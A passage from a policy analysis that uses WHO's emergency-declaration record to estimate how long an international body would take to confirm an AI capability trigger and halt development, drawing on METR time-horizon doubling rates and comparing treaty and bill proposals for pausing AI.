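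A simpler test might take only hours, but a result that might halt a major company would probably get at least as much checking as METR gives a research chart. Fourteen days is therefore a reasonable allowance for a body that already has the model and the test.

For a body that starts without either, the best guide is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which took 85 days from the start of work to publication. Adding these two figures to the four outcomes gives the total confirmation time in days:

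| Outcome | Model and test already in hand (14 days) | Outside assessment from the start (85 days) |
|---|---|---|
| The executive acts first | 16 | 87 |
| The committee agrees at once | 23 | 94 |
| The committee defers once | 41 | 112 |
| The committee defers repeatedly | 296 | 367 |
| Median | 23 | 94 |
| Mean | 55 | 126 |

WHO's median confirmation time of about 70 days falls between the two medians. Access to the evidence makes a difference of 71 days in every row, far more than a single deferral adds to the fastest route. The body could also save up to a week by calling its committee while the tests are still running.

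Events at Anthropic provide a rough check on the estimate of 112 days for an outside assessment followed by one deferral. Anthropic's announcement that it had met its own threshold came 118 days after 15 July, the cut-off date for the models that METR thought might already have crossed it. The two figures are close partly by coincidence, because the 118 days include four weeks before METR started work, and no committee was involved. The check is also not independent, because the 85 days come from the same episode.

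### Turning days into growth

A quantity that doubles every D days grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) during a delay of L days. The table applies this formula to a delay of eight days, as in the COVID-19 deferral, and to one of 30 days, as in the 2022 mpox deliberation.

| Delay | Doubling time 120 days | Doubling time 30 days | Doubling time 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 1.05 | 1.20 | 2.2 |
| 30 days | 1.19 | 2.0 | 19.5 |

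A committee that deferred for a month would miss an increase of less than a fifth under the slowest growth in the table, and an almost twentyfold increase under the fastest. Whether WHO's pace is fast enough for AI therefore depends mostly on how quickly AI is improving when the alert comes.

### How fast AI capability is doubling

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure with a doubling time. It is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works, since AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

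In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon doubles every 196.5 days over the full record, which begins with models from 2019, and every 130.8 days since 2023. METR's earlier figure for the period since 2023 was 165.3 days. It fell by a fifth when METR added tasks to its test set, so the choice of tasks noticeably affects the measured pace.

The pace has probably risen since January. The 1.9-fold speed-up that METR measured on Anthropic's index amounts to about two years of earlier progress in one year, according to Bot Mutiny. If the time horizon of Anthropic's models had sped up by the same factor, its doubling time would be:

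```
130.8 days / 1.9  = 69 days
130.8 days / 1.4  = 93 days   (with all developers' models included)
```

This is only an illustration, because the index and the time horizon measure different things and their baseline periods overlap only partly. METR offered two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The first explanation would support the longer doubling time.

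Researchers also disagree about whether the doubling time is constant. METR found in March 2025 that a steady exponential fitted the time horizon much better than a curve of accelerating growth. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested several curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. Three of its four measures, including the METR horizon, gave strong evidence of acceleration. The acceleration apparently came from reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. If Epoch AI is right, a doubling time from the past few years would underestimate growth during a future delay.

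The strongest counter-evidence comes from inside two AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For the same models and an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The gap was larger still for the most advanced models:

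```
horizon extrapolated to 1 September 2026   26.7 hours
OpenAI's internal estimate                 26.7 / 133 = 0.20 hours, or 12 minutes
Google's internal estimate                 26.7 / 177 = 0.15 hours, or 9 minutes
```

A lower level does not by itself mean slower growth, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that finding is right, less growth would be missed during a delay for real research work than for benchmark tasks. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration, and lists as one objection the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead. The comparison is a good reason not to treat 69 days as the pace of all useful AI work, but it does not refute METR's finding about Anthropic.

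### Errors in the level and errors in the pace

METR's doubling time is more reliable than its estimate of how capable a given model is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people. The reanalysis did not test whether METR recruited stronger experts for the harder tasks, which could also bias the doubling time.

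An AI trigger set at a particular horizon would inherit the larger error. A factor of 2.3 can be converted into time:

```
log2(2.3) = 1.2 doublings
1.2 x 130.8 days = 157 days
```

Two competent teams could therefore disagree by five months about when a model line crossed the threshold, which is longer than any outcome in the estimate except repeated deferral. The choice of task matters even more. OpenAI's 33-fold gap between benchmark and internal horizons is about five doublings, or some 660 days at the same pace, so a trigger defined on benchmark tasks would go off almost two years before one defined on real research work. Governments that agreed on a horizon without fixing the tasks and the human comparison would leave much more uncertainty than a slow committee could add.

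### Models of an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI research, which produces better systems, which improve the research further. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, as quoted by John K. Clark on a discussion list, once AI can do all of the research, AI software might soon double "every few days or faster", compared with every few months when the paper was written. "Software" here means the algorithms, not the computing power that runs them.

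The table below converts the doubling times, taking "every few days" to mean three days. Its columns are the COVID-19 deferral and the median confirmation times with and without prior access to the model.

| Source of the doubling time | Doubling time | 8 days | 23 days | 94 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR horizon since 2019 | 197 days | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.4 |
| METR horizon since 2023 | 131 days | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.6 |
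| The same, sped up 1.9 times | 69 days | 1.08 | 1.26 | 2.6 |
| Intelligence explosion | 3 days | 6.3 | about 200 | about 3 billion |

The rows measure different quantities, so only their growth rates can be compared. The figure of 3 billion is not a forecast, because some limit would stop the growth long before that point. It shows only that a three-month confirmation would be useless in those conditions. Even during the eight-day deferral, which would make little difference at any pace measured so far, the quantity would grow more than sixfold.

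At the measured rates, governments could compensate for the wait by setting the trigger lower. With a doubling time of 131 days and a confirmation time of 94 days, they would have to set it at about 61% of the level they feared. If the doubling time were three days, they would have to confirm the trigger before the explosion began.

Whether such an explosion would happen depends largely on the returns to software research. Progress can accelerate if each doubling of cumulative research effort produces more than one doubling of software, but it slows down if each produces less than one. Forethought also considers two constraints that might slow progress. Researchers may need fast-growing computing power to find better algorithms, and training each new system takes time. Training time is especially relevant to a committee, because a system that takes weeks to train cannot easily be replaced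 every three days, though developers could still improve an existing model in other ways.

An explosion would also break the conversion formula, which assumes that the doubling time stays the same during the delay. Suppose that the first doubling takes 30 days and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before:

```
30 + 24 + 19 + 15        = about 89 days for four doublings
30 + 24 + 19 + 15 + 12   = about 101 days for five doublings
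```

Over the 94 days of the slower median, capability would grow between 16- and 32-fold. With a fixed 30-day doubling time, it would grow 8.8-fold. An official who assumed the pace measured at the first alert would hold would therefore underestimate growth during the wait by at least 45%.

### Why the rare long delay matters most

Growth compounds, so the average growth missed is larger than the growth during the average delay. Applying the base-case probabilities to the four outcomes for a body that already has the model gives:

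```
doubling time 131 days
0.1 x 1.09 + 0.5 x 1.13 + 0.3 x 1.24 + 0.1 x 4.79  = 1.5

doubling time 30 days
0.1 x 1.45 + 0.5 x 1.70 + 0.3 x 2.58 + 0.1 x 934   = 95
```

At the measured pace, the average factor of 1.5 is already well above the median of 1.13. At a 30-day doubling time, the repeated deferral accounts for 98% of the average. A body that usually decides in three weeks could therefore be dangerous to rely on if it occasionally takes ten months, and the faster AI improves, the greater the danger. But a committee might hurry once it saw capability growing that fast. WHO's experts hurried over COVID-19, but not over Ebola in 2018.

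### Capability and harm

None of these factors measures harm, so a model with a horizon 1.2 times as long is not necessarily 1.2 times as dangerous. If current models nearly had a skill needed to design a weapon, a 5% improvement in that skill could greatly increase the danger, while doubling some other skill might not change it. Harm also depends on who can use the model and what safeguards are in place.

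METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do any job that people do in eight-hour days. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. AI systems do worse on messier work. The human comparison is also with someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, not an experienced employee.

Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the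 usual assumption roughly held, so each doubling may add a fairly steady amount of difficulty for models that now handle tasks of several hours. But some of the rapid growth in earlier years may have come from models crossing the range where difficulty barely rose.

### Growth in jumps

The formula assumes steady growth, but a new model can bring a large part of a year's progress at once. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, estimated that model's horizon at 87 hours, up from about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a sevenfold increase or nearly three doublings. The estimate is very uncertain. When METR added an early version of the model to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

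If the jump was anywhere near that size, the timing of a delay would matter as much as its length. A committee that deferred for eight days between two models would miss no increase, but if the new model arrived during those eight days, the committee could miss a sevenfold increase. The smooth formula gives a factor of 1.04 in both cases. A committee that deferred would therefore need to know when the developer expected its next model.

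### From confirmation to a halt

Confirmation only starts the process of stopping development. Unless the terms already exist, somebody has to write them. Governments then have to impose the halt and the developer has to comply:

```
time to a halt = confirmation time + time to impose the halt
```

The British government imposed its first COVID-19 lockdown 53 days after WHO's declaration. If a home government took as long to impose an AI halt after confirmation, the median of 94 days would become 147. At a doubling time of 131 days, capability would grow 1.6-fold by the date of confirmation and 2.2-fold by the time development stopped. The comparison is imperfect, because WHO's declaration did not require a lockdown, while a binding agreement would presumably set a date for the halt. If it did not, a government that wanted its company to keep its lead could delay the halt without disputing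 that the company had crossed the line.

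## Rules that would shorten confirmation, and what each costs

Governments could save the most time by giving a standing panel advance access to the evidence and by letting a halt begin automatically if the panel misses a deadline. Letting an executive declare first would usually save only about a week. The table applies five rules to the estimates for an AI trigger. The savings overlap, so adding them would overstate the total.

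| Rule | Delay it removes | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| The executive declares first | Waiting for the committee to meet and agree | 7 days if the committee would have agreed at once, 25 if it would have deferred once |
| Numerical criteria with a fixed date for looking again | Long gaps between meetings | About four weeks on average, with meetings a week apart |
| An intermediate alert level | None directly | None, but preparation could start earlier |
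| A standing panel with access to secrets | Assembling experts and negotiating access | Up to 78 days |
| A halt by default after a deadline | Everything after the deadline | 64 days, for a 30-day deadline and a 94-day confirmation |

### Declaring first

A rule that lets an executive act alone removes the wait for experts to assemble and agree. Tedros acted alone on Ebola in May 2026, and the evidence he had then justified it. The rule saves the most time when the committee would have been divided.

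But one person can be wrong or give in to a powerful government, and a committee that meets afterwards will rarely reverse a public decision. Defenders of the rule can answer that a declaration does less harm if it expires unless others confirm it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes this approach. The institute is a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. Its treaty would create a technical body whose Director-General could tighten the limits on AI training immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, approved it.

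Emergency limits lasting 30 days would cover the median of 23 days if the body already had the model and the test. If it had to arrange an outside assessment, the limits would lapse about two months before it could confirm the trigger.

### The false-alarm dispute of 2009

WHO's fastest declaration also led to its worst dispute over a false alarm. It declared H1N1 influenza an emergency in April 2009, and the pandemic was much milder than many experts had feared. WHO's critics included the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, according to ECDC, the European Union's disease control agency. Some critics alleged that WHO had overstated the risk under pressure from drug companies.

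The dispute was mostly about WHO's later announcement, in June 2009, of phase 6, the top of a separate scale for influenza pandemics. This activated some governments' advance contracts for vaccines. Critics also accused WHO of removing severity from its definition of a pandemic in April 2009, which WHO denied (IP-Watch, 2010). Millions of vaccine doses went unused, according to a press summary by KFF.

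A committee of outside experts, chaired by Harvey Fineberg of the US Institute of Medicine, answered WHO's critics in *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011). It argued that people should judge WHO by what it knew at the time. Of 899 hospital patients in Mexico in spring 2009, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. That August, advisers to the US president described a scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The midpoint of that range was about five times the later estimate. The committee found no evidence of commercial influence and concluded that WHO had delayed declaring phase 6 until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions.

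It did find faults. The official definition of a pandemic depended only on spread, but a WHO web page had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO then changed the page without explanation, so it looked as if WHO had secretly changed the definition. WHO had also consulted only some of the Emergency Committee's members before moving from phase 4 to phase 5.

The review is good evidence against the charge of corruption. Although WHO's own Director-General had proposed it, its members read internal documents freely and heard testimony in public. It is weaker evidence against the complaint about cost, because a reasonable decision can still waste money. The vaccine contracts depended on a criterion that measured how far the virus had spread but not how dangerous it was. A halt tied to a single AI measurement could begin for an equally poor reason.

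### Numbers and review dates

Clear numbers would leave a committee less to argue about, and a fixed date would prevent long gaps between meetings. If the committee had to meet again within a week of each deferral, the average time from the decision to act to confirmation would fall from 41 days to about 13:

```
mean = 0.10 x 2 + 0.50 x 9 + 0.30 x (7 + 7 + 2) + 0.10 x (7 + 3 x 7 + 2)
     = 0.2 + 4.5 + 4.8 + 3.0
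     = 12.5 days
```

This is optimistic, because it assumes the committee would defer no more often than before. Weekly meetings about Ebola in 2018 would probably have produced many more refusals, since the members changed their advice only when the virus reached Goma. The committee would also have to treat the numbers as binding. The conditions the mpox committee set in June 2022 led only to another debate.

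A number that is easy to check may measure the wrong thing, as happened in 2009. Fineberg's committee recommended that WHO assess severity with several indicators and state how uncertain each estimate was. That would be more accurate but give people more to argue about. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes the same trade-off in rules for relaxing limits on AI, where conditions that reflect the real risk more faithfully are usually harder to verify.

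AI researchers have not agreed on how much training computation should bring a model under regulation. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, compared proposals with thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Any threshold also goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after two years, a model just under an unchanged threshold could be as capable as one that once needed nine times as much computation. One proposal includes a review of the threshold at least once a year, while other researchers want a review every couple of months.

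Defenders reply that computation is easy to count and that a threshold need only pick out models for closer examination, but that examination is the slow part. Scholefield and colleagues cite a researcher named Righetti, who argues that a model which can answer biology questions cannot necessarily help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests tests that would persuade sceptics, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with AI help. Such a trial could take months, so governments would have to run it before an alert.

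### An alert level in between

WHO's committee twice asked for an intermediate alert in January 2020. According to WHO, on 23 January it called for "a more nuanced system" that would better reflect an outbreak's severity, impact and required measures. A week later, after advising a declaration, the committee asked WHO to keep exploring the idea without reopening treaty negotiations, according to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting* (2020).

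Governments reopened the treaty anyway. In 2022 a working group suggested that they discuss intermediate or regional alerts, Devex reported. The United States proposed regional emergencies and an intermediate alert for events that fell short of a PHEIC but might need an international response. South Korea, New Zealand, Russia and India had similar ideas, according to Third World Network, an advocacy group that followed the talks. The subject had moved to informal meetings by the fourth round, according to the contents list of Third World Network's *The Road to IHR Reform*.

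A later negotiating text contained two new levels, an "early action alert" below the PHEIC and a "pandemic emergency" above it. Governments adopted only the pandemic emergency, which cannot speed up a PHEIC declaration because it applies only to events that are already PHEICs.

An intermediate level might have helped in January 2020, because members who thought a full declaration too "restrictive" could have supported a milder one on 22 or 23 January, a week before the full declaration. But a divided committee could also choose the middle level to avoid a harder decision, and then stay at that level. Devex reported that a review committee warned an intermediate alert would not fix governments' failure to act on WHO's advice. The warning is convincing given how little most governments did after the full declaration.

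Fineberg's committee found that WHO's influenza scale had more stages than different responses, and suggested cutting it to three stages. A middle level for AI would therefore need consequences of its own. It could require a developer to preserve its records, give evaluators the model and postpone its next large training run. These steps would disrupt the developer much less than a halt, so governments might agree to them sooner, and evaluators could start work before anyone had confirmed the trigger.

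### A standing panel

A standing panel would have saved WHO only days, because WHO's committees have met soon after the decision to convene them. A standing panel for AI would save much more time, because its members could have clearance and access to companies' data before an alert. Access accounts for 71 of the 78 days in the table.

Settling conflicts of interest in advance would also protect the panel's reputation. Five members of the H1N1 committee and one adviser declared possible conflicts. WHO excluded none of them, and it kept all the members' names secret until August 2010 to shield them from outside pressure, which made people more suspicious. The review found no improper influence, but it did find that WHO had managed the conflicts badly (Zarocostas, *WHO processes on dealing with a pandemic need to be overhauled*, *BMJ*). It recommended that WHO publish the names and interests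 of proposed members, invite public comment and appoint an ethics officer.

If the panel were permanent, companies and governments would know years in advance whom to lobby, and members chosen before an event might lack the skills it required. Defenders can reply that fixed terms and extra advisers for each case would reduce these problems, and that negotiating access during an emergency would be worse.

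Deadlines for experts help only if they cover the slow steps. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic circulated a draft bill in the US Congress in 2026 that would require registered evaluators to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. A three-day limit on that reporting step would have cut only four days from METR's 85-day assessment of Anthropic.

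### A halt by default

A default rule would start a halt on a fixed day after an alert unless the panel objected. Its best feature is that a developer could no longer gain time by withholding data, as it could with a WHO-style committee. Only evidence could persuade the panel to object, so a developer that withheld data would let the halt start on schedule.

WHO has no such rule for emergencies, and its temporary recommendations lapse unless the Director-General extends them. But governments do accept silence as consent when they amend the Regulations. The 2024 amendments bind every state that did not reject them in time. However, those governments had many months to study a text, whereas an AI panel might have 30 days to study a model.

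The rule could fail in two opposite ways. If objecting were easy, a cautious or captured panel would object every time and the deadline would have no effect. If the panel had to show that the model was safe, it could almost never object honestly, because current tests cannot certify a system as safe, according to a statement by Britain's AI Security Institute that Scholefield and colleagues cite. Nearly every alert would then cause a halt, and a competitor could stop a rival by raising one.

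Some proposals accept that burden of proof. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, cited in a review by Scholefield and colleagues, want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as other dangerous industries must. That standard is reasonable for building a much more powerful system, but a lower one would work better for an emergency deadline. The panel could object if it found no credible evidence that the model had crossed the line. Governments would also have to limit who could start the clock, for example to accredited evaluators and the panel's own members.

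### What AI proposals choose

Proposals for AI differ most in what happens before anyone has made a decision. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 operations, so nobody would have to confirm that a particular model was dangerous. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also bases its "Compute Pause Button" on a limit on computation. In the US Congress, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the Senate in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed safety legislation. These plans avoid a slow confirmation, but a slow agency or a divided Congress could prolong the halt.

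Other plans let development continue until someone intervenes. Scholefield and colleagues would give an international network of AI safety institutes authority to pause development if audits found unacceptable risks. They also describe schemes, including Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's "coordinated pausing", in which developers' permission to continue depends on the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

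Anthropic's draft bill sets the highest bar. A judge in Washington could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Leaving the decision to a court would protect developers from arbitrary halts. But Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill would arguably make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised revisions after the criticism. Requiring the risk to be imminent is a particular problem for a trigger, which is meant to act on a capability before anyone is about to use it.

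*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) concerns a single national project to build human-level AI. Any employee could start a short pause, and longer ones would need approval from increasingly senior people.

| Proposal | Who decides | Agreement needed | Time limit | Review or appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, emergency limits | Director-General | One person; the US and China to extend | Immediate, for 30 days | Executive Council |
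| Scher and colleagues, inspections | Executive Council | Consensus | Access within 24 hours of the decision | Disputes go to the same council |
| *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* | Any employee, then senior staff and a board | Simple majority of the board if reversible, supermajority if not | First halt is immediate | Board examines a safety case before training resumes |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A judge | One judge | Evaluators report within 72 hours of finishing | The court rules before any halt |
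| Sanders and Casar | Congress, then a new agency | Ordinary legislation | Until the agency has rules | The agency reviews models |
| Finke | Signatory states, then a new expert organisation | Agreement on a treaty | A fixed first period | Withdrawal at four months' notice |

The centralised project's voting rule is the most useful of these for an AI trigger. A simple majority could impose a pause, since a pause is usually reversible, but ending it might be irreversible and could therefore require a supermajority.

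Under the inspection rules of Scher and colleagues, a government must answer a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time that the chemical weapons treaty allows. But an inspection needs the consent of both council members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own site, and the 24-hour limit on access would never begin. The WHO treaty has a similar gap, with no deadline for the decision itself.

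The draft's alternative is more dangerous because it would let a state with credible evidence of a violation sabotage or even bomb another country's AI facilities as a last resort, with the council reviewing the attack afterwards. If that review also needed consensus, the attacker could block a finding against itself. Declaring first is defensible for a pause because a pause, unlike an air strike, can be reversed.

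Finke's right of withdrawal is the closest thing to an appeal for a government that thinks a limit has become a mistake. Withdrawal requires four months' notice. That period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and would let signatories respond if an outsider began to catch up. It is far too long to remedy a mistaken halt of a few weeks.

### A needless week and a late week

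There are good reasons to fear a needless halt. It would postpone medical, scientific and economic benefits, and let any country that ignored it catch up. It might also go on too long, because temporary measures tend to last. WHO's polio emergency of May 2014 was still in force more than eight years later, although its recommendations had to be renewed every three months. False alarms may also make officials more hesitant. Margaret Chan took seven days to declare H1N1 an emergency in 2009, but 138 days to declare one over Ebola in 2014. Criticism over H1N1 might have contributed to the delay, but we can't tell from the dates alone.

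People who fear delay answer that a developer can make up a week of lost work but cannot always undo the harm from a week of dangerous work. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous capability, so governments that wait for proof may find out too late. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would require more invasive measures.

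*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out the two errors for a treaty like this. If governments wrongly refuse to sign, the result could be human extinction. If they halt, they risk losing AI's benefits and falling behind countries that do not comply. That comparison strongly favours a halt if the danger is real, but a single alert may be false. The decision then depends on how likely it is to be true:

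```
p = chance that the alert is genuine
F = cost of a needless week-long halt
L = harm from starting a necessary halt a week late

halt at once if   p x L > (1 - p) x F
break-even        p = F / (F + L)

L = F        p = 50%
L = 10 F     p = 9%
L = 100 F    p = 1%
```

If halting a week late is ten times as bad as halting for a week needlessly, governments should halt even when ten alerts in 11 are false. Those who fear needless halts can fairly object that F would not stay the same. By the tenth false alarm, companies might ignore the rule and governments might repeal it.

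L depends on the pace of progress, because a week's delay usually matters little at the measured pace but a great deal in an intelligence explosion. Faster progress therefore strengthens the case for acting early. It also strengthens the case against acting alone, since a rival that ignored the halt would gain more ground.

Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months. A week-long halt would use up about 3% of that lead if it bound only the United States, and none if it bound both countries. But a week is probably too short to settle an alert, since even a body with the model and the test needs about two weeks to gather evidence. If the United States acted alone, a needless halt lasting the whole 23-day confirmation would use up about a tenth of its lead, and four in a year would stop its developers for three months.
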